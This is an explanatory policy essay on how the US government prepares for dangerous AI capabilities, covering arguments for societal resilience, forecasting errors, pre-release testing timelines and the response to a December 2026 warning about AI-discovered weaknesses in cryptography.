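Kapoor and Narayanan think that governments should improve ordinary policymaking instead of seeking exceptional powers over AI. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal democratic processes. By this standard, the June order on Fable 5 was extraordinary because it was meant to prevent future attacks, it restricted the model's maker and lawful users, and the government did not publish it.

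They would rather build resilience, the ability of the wider society to withstand attacks. Companies and governments would pay people who report software flaws, help schools and hospitals search their own systems for flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that defenders have long had automatic tools that find flaws far faster than people can, and that making these tools freely available strengthened software. They argue that restricting models gains only a few months and may lead to ever stricter controls on research and publication. They also cite the US government's attempt to limit encryption software in the 1990s. The courts and the executive branch later undid most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

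The comparison with older tools is incomplete because those tools mostly found flaws, while Mythos could also carry out multi-step attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the work they recommend, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. But they accept that voluntary testing before release could help defenders prepare. The disagreement is about whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile, which depends on how much defenders can fix in that time.

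### Forecasts as a warning

A good forecast could give defenders more time than any testing period, but forecasters have often underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3 per cent and AI specialists said 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups scored badly, but one missed forecast isn't enough to tell whether their odds were unreasonable.

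A government can protect itself against forecasts that predict a dangerous AI ability too late by asking how likely the ability is to arrive before officials could be ready for it. If preparing takes a year and forecasters give a 15 per cent chance of arrival within that year, the government should consider starting now, even if the most likely date is three years away. Regular measurements of the same ability, like those Britain has made of AI hacking since 2023, would show whether the forecast needs revising.

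### Thirty days against the usual pace

Suppose a company gives the government a new model on day 0 under Executive Order 14409, and its "trusted partners" get it on day 30. The table shows how long the government's tasks usually take if officials start them all on day 0.

| Task | Usual time | Compared with the 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model with staff and access ready | About 3 days, as in Britain's work on Fable 5's safeguards | 27 days to spare |
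| Get access for an agency left out at first | 64 days, as for CISA and Mythos | 34 days late |
| Hire a federal employee | About 101 days on average in 2023 | 71 days late |
| Sign a large new contract | From under a month to more than four years, in a 2018 GAO review of weapons contracts | Usually late |
| Fix half of a set of serious software flaws | About 55 days after a fix is available, according to Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches | 25 days late |

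The hiring figure comes from the government's personnel office, which aims to hire within 80 days. Hiring a tester who needs a security clearance may take longer. An average of GAO's range would mean little because the range is so wide and weapons are so unlike software. It is safest to assume that a government will test the next model with the people and contracts it already has.

Some of these tasks have to happen one after another. An agency would need about 159 days to hire a tester (101 days), test the model (3) and wait for network owners to fix half of what the tester found (55). With staff and access ready, it would need about 58. Preparation removes the longest delay, but most of the remaining time goes to repairs, which more testers can't shorten.

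If owners start fixing flaws when testing ends on day 3 and work at the rate Verizon measured, they will have fixed about 29 per cent by day 30 and about 67 per cent by day 90, the length of the window in an earlier draft of the order. These estimates are optimistic, because software makers first have to write the fixes, and some owners never install them. They also leave out the further time trusted partners have with a model before its public release. But they show that two extra months can be useful, which weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's case against delay. They also support the case for resilience, because owners working twice as fast would fix nearly as many flaws in 30 days as they would in 60 at the current rate.

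### The encryption warning of December 2026

The most recent test of this preparation came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't simply correct them, and users have to switch to different algorithms. The companies told the US government before the public and are withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

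The government was unusually well placed to respond because it had spent years preparing for a different danger. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so NIST ran a long public competition for algorithms designed to resist one and published its first "post-quantum" standards in 2024. These standards also happen to avoid the weaknesses that the AI companies found.

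In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant encryption (Kelley, *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use*, 2026). It brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Days later the White House budget office told agencies to move in phases and submit plans (Kelley, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*, 2026). In October NIST issued a roadmap for the work (Dille, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*, 2026).

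| Who could act | Plan already in place | Response in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, for classified and military networks | New purchases must use post-quantum algorithms from 1 January 2027 | Told operators to list their old algorithms and identify equipment that they can't update |
| Civilian agencies | Phased change by 2030 | NIST told them to speed up and promised a faster timetable |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Change their own systems over several years | Moved the date to the first half of 2027 |
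| Utilities and other organisations short of money or staff | Often little of their own | Still needed money, staff and help from suppliers |

On 2 December, three days before the companies' announcement, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to new cryptography, Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies backed the government the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026). After Mythos, by contrast, agency technology chiefs complained that nobody had told them what to do. In December, standards, deadlines and responsible offices already existed,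 and officials mainly had to make people move faster.

However, the companies volunteered the warning and might not do so next time. They are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell how long the government took to act. Even so, the federal deadline looks slow compared with the companies' own. Since two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, others may find them too. For illustration, if a hostile laboratory had an assumed 20 per cent chance of finding them each year, the chance would be about 11 per cent over the next six months and 49 per cent over three years.

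The government communicated poorly with the public. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, published only one short statement before the weekend and named no algorithms. People were left to guess. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him the widely used P-256 method was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed changes that take important systems offline. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Keeping the method secret is sensible while the old algorithms remain in use. But organisations can't set priorities without knowing which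 systems to change first, and telling them would help an attacker much less than revealing the method.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, it could have exploited them against foreign networks while everyone else kept relying on the same algorithms. Only people with access to secret files can answer that. He also doubts that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws covers mathematical ones.

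The replacement algorithms may need replacing one day too. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The company found no practical way to break them but, according to Otto, became "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to systems in use. NIST remains confident in the standards. Still, a government buying equipment that will last twenty years should make sure it can change the algorithms inside.
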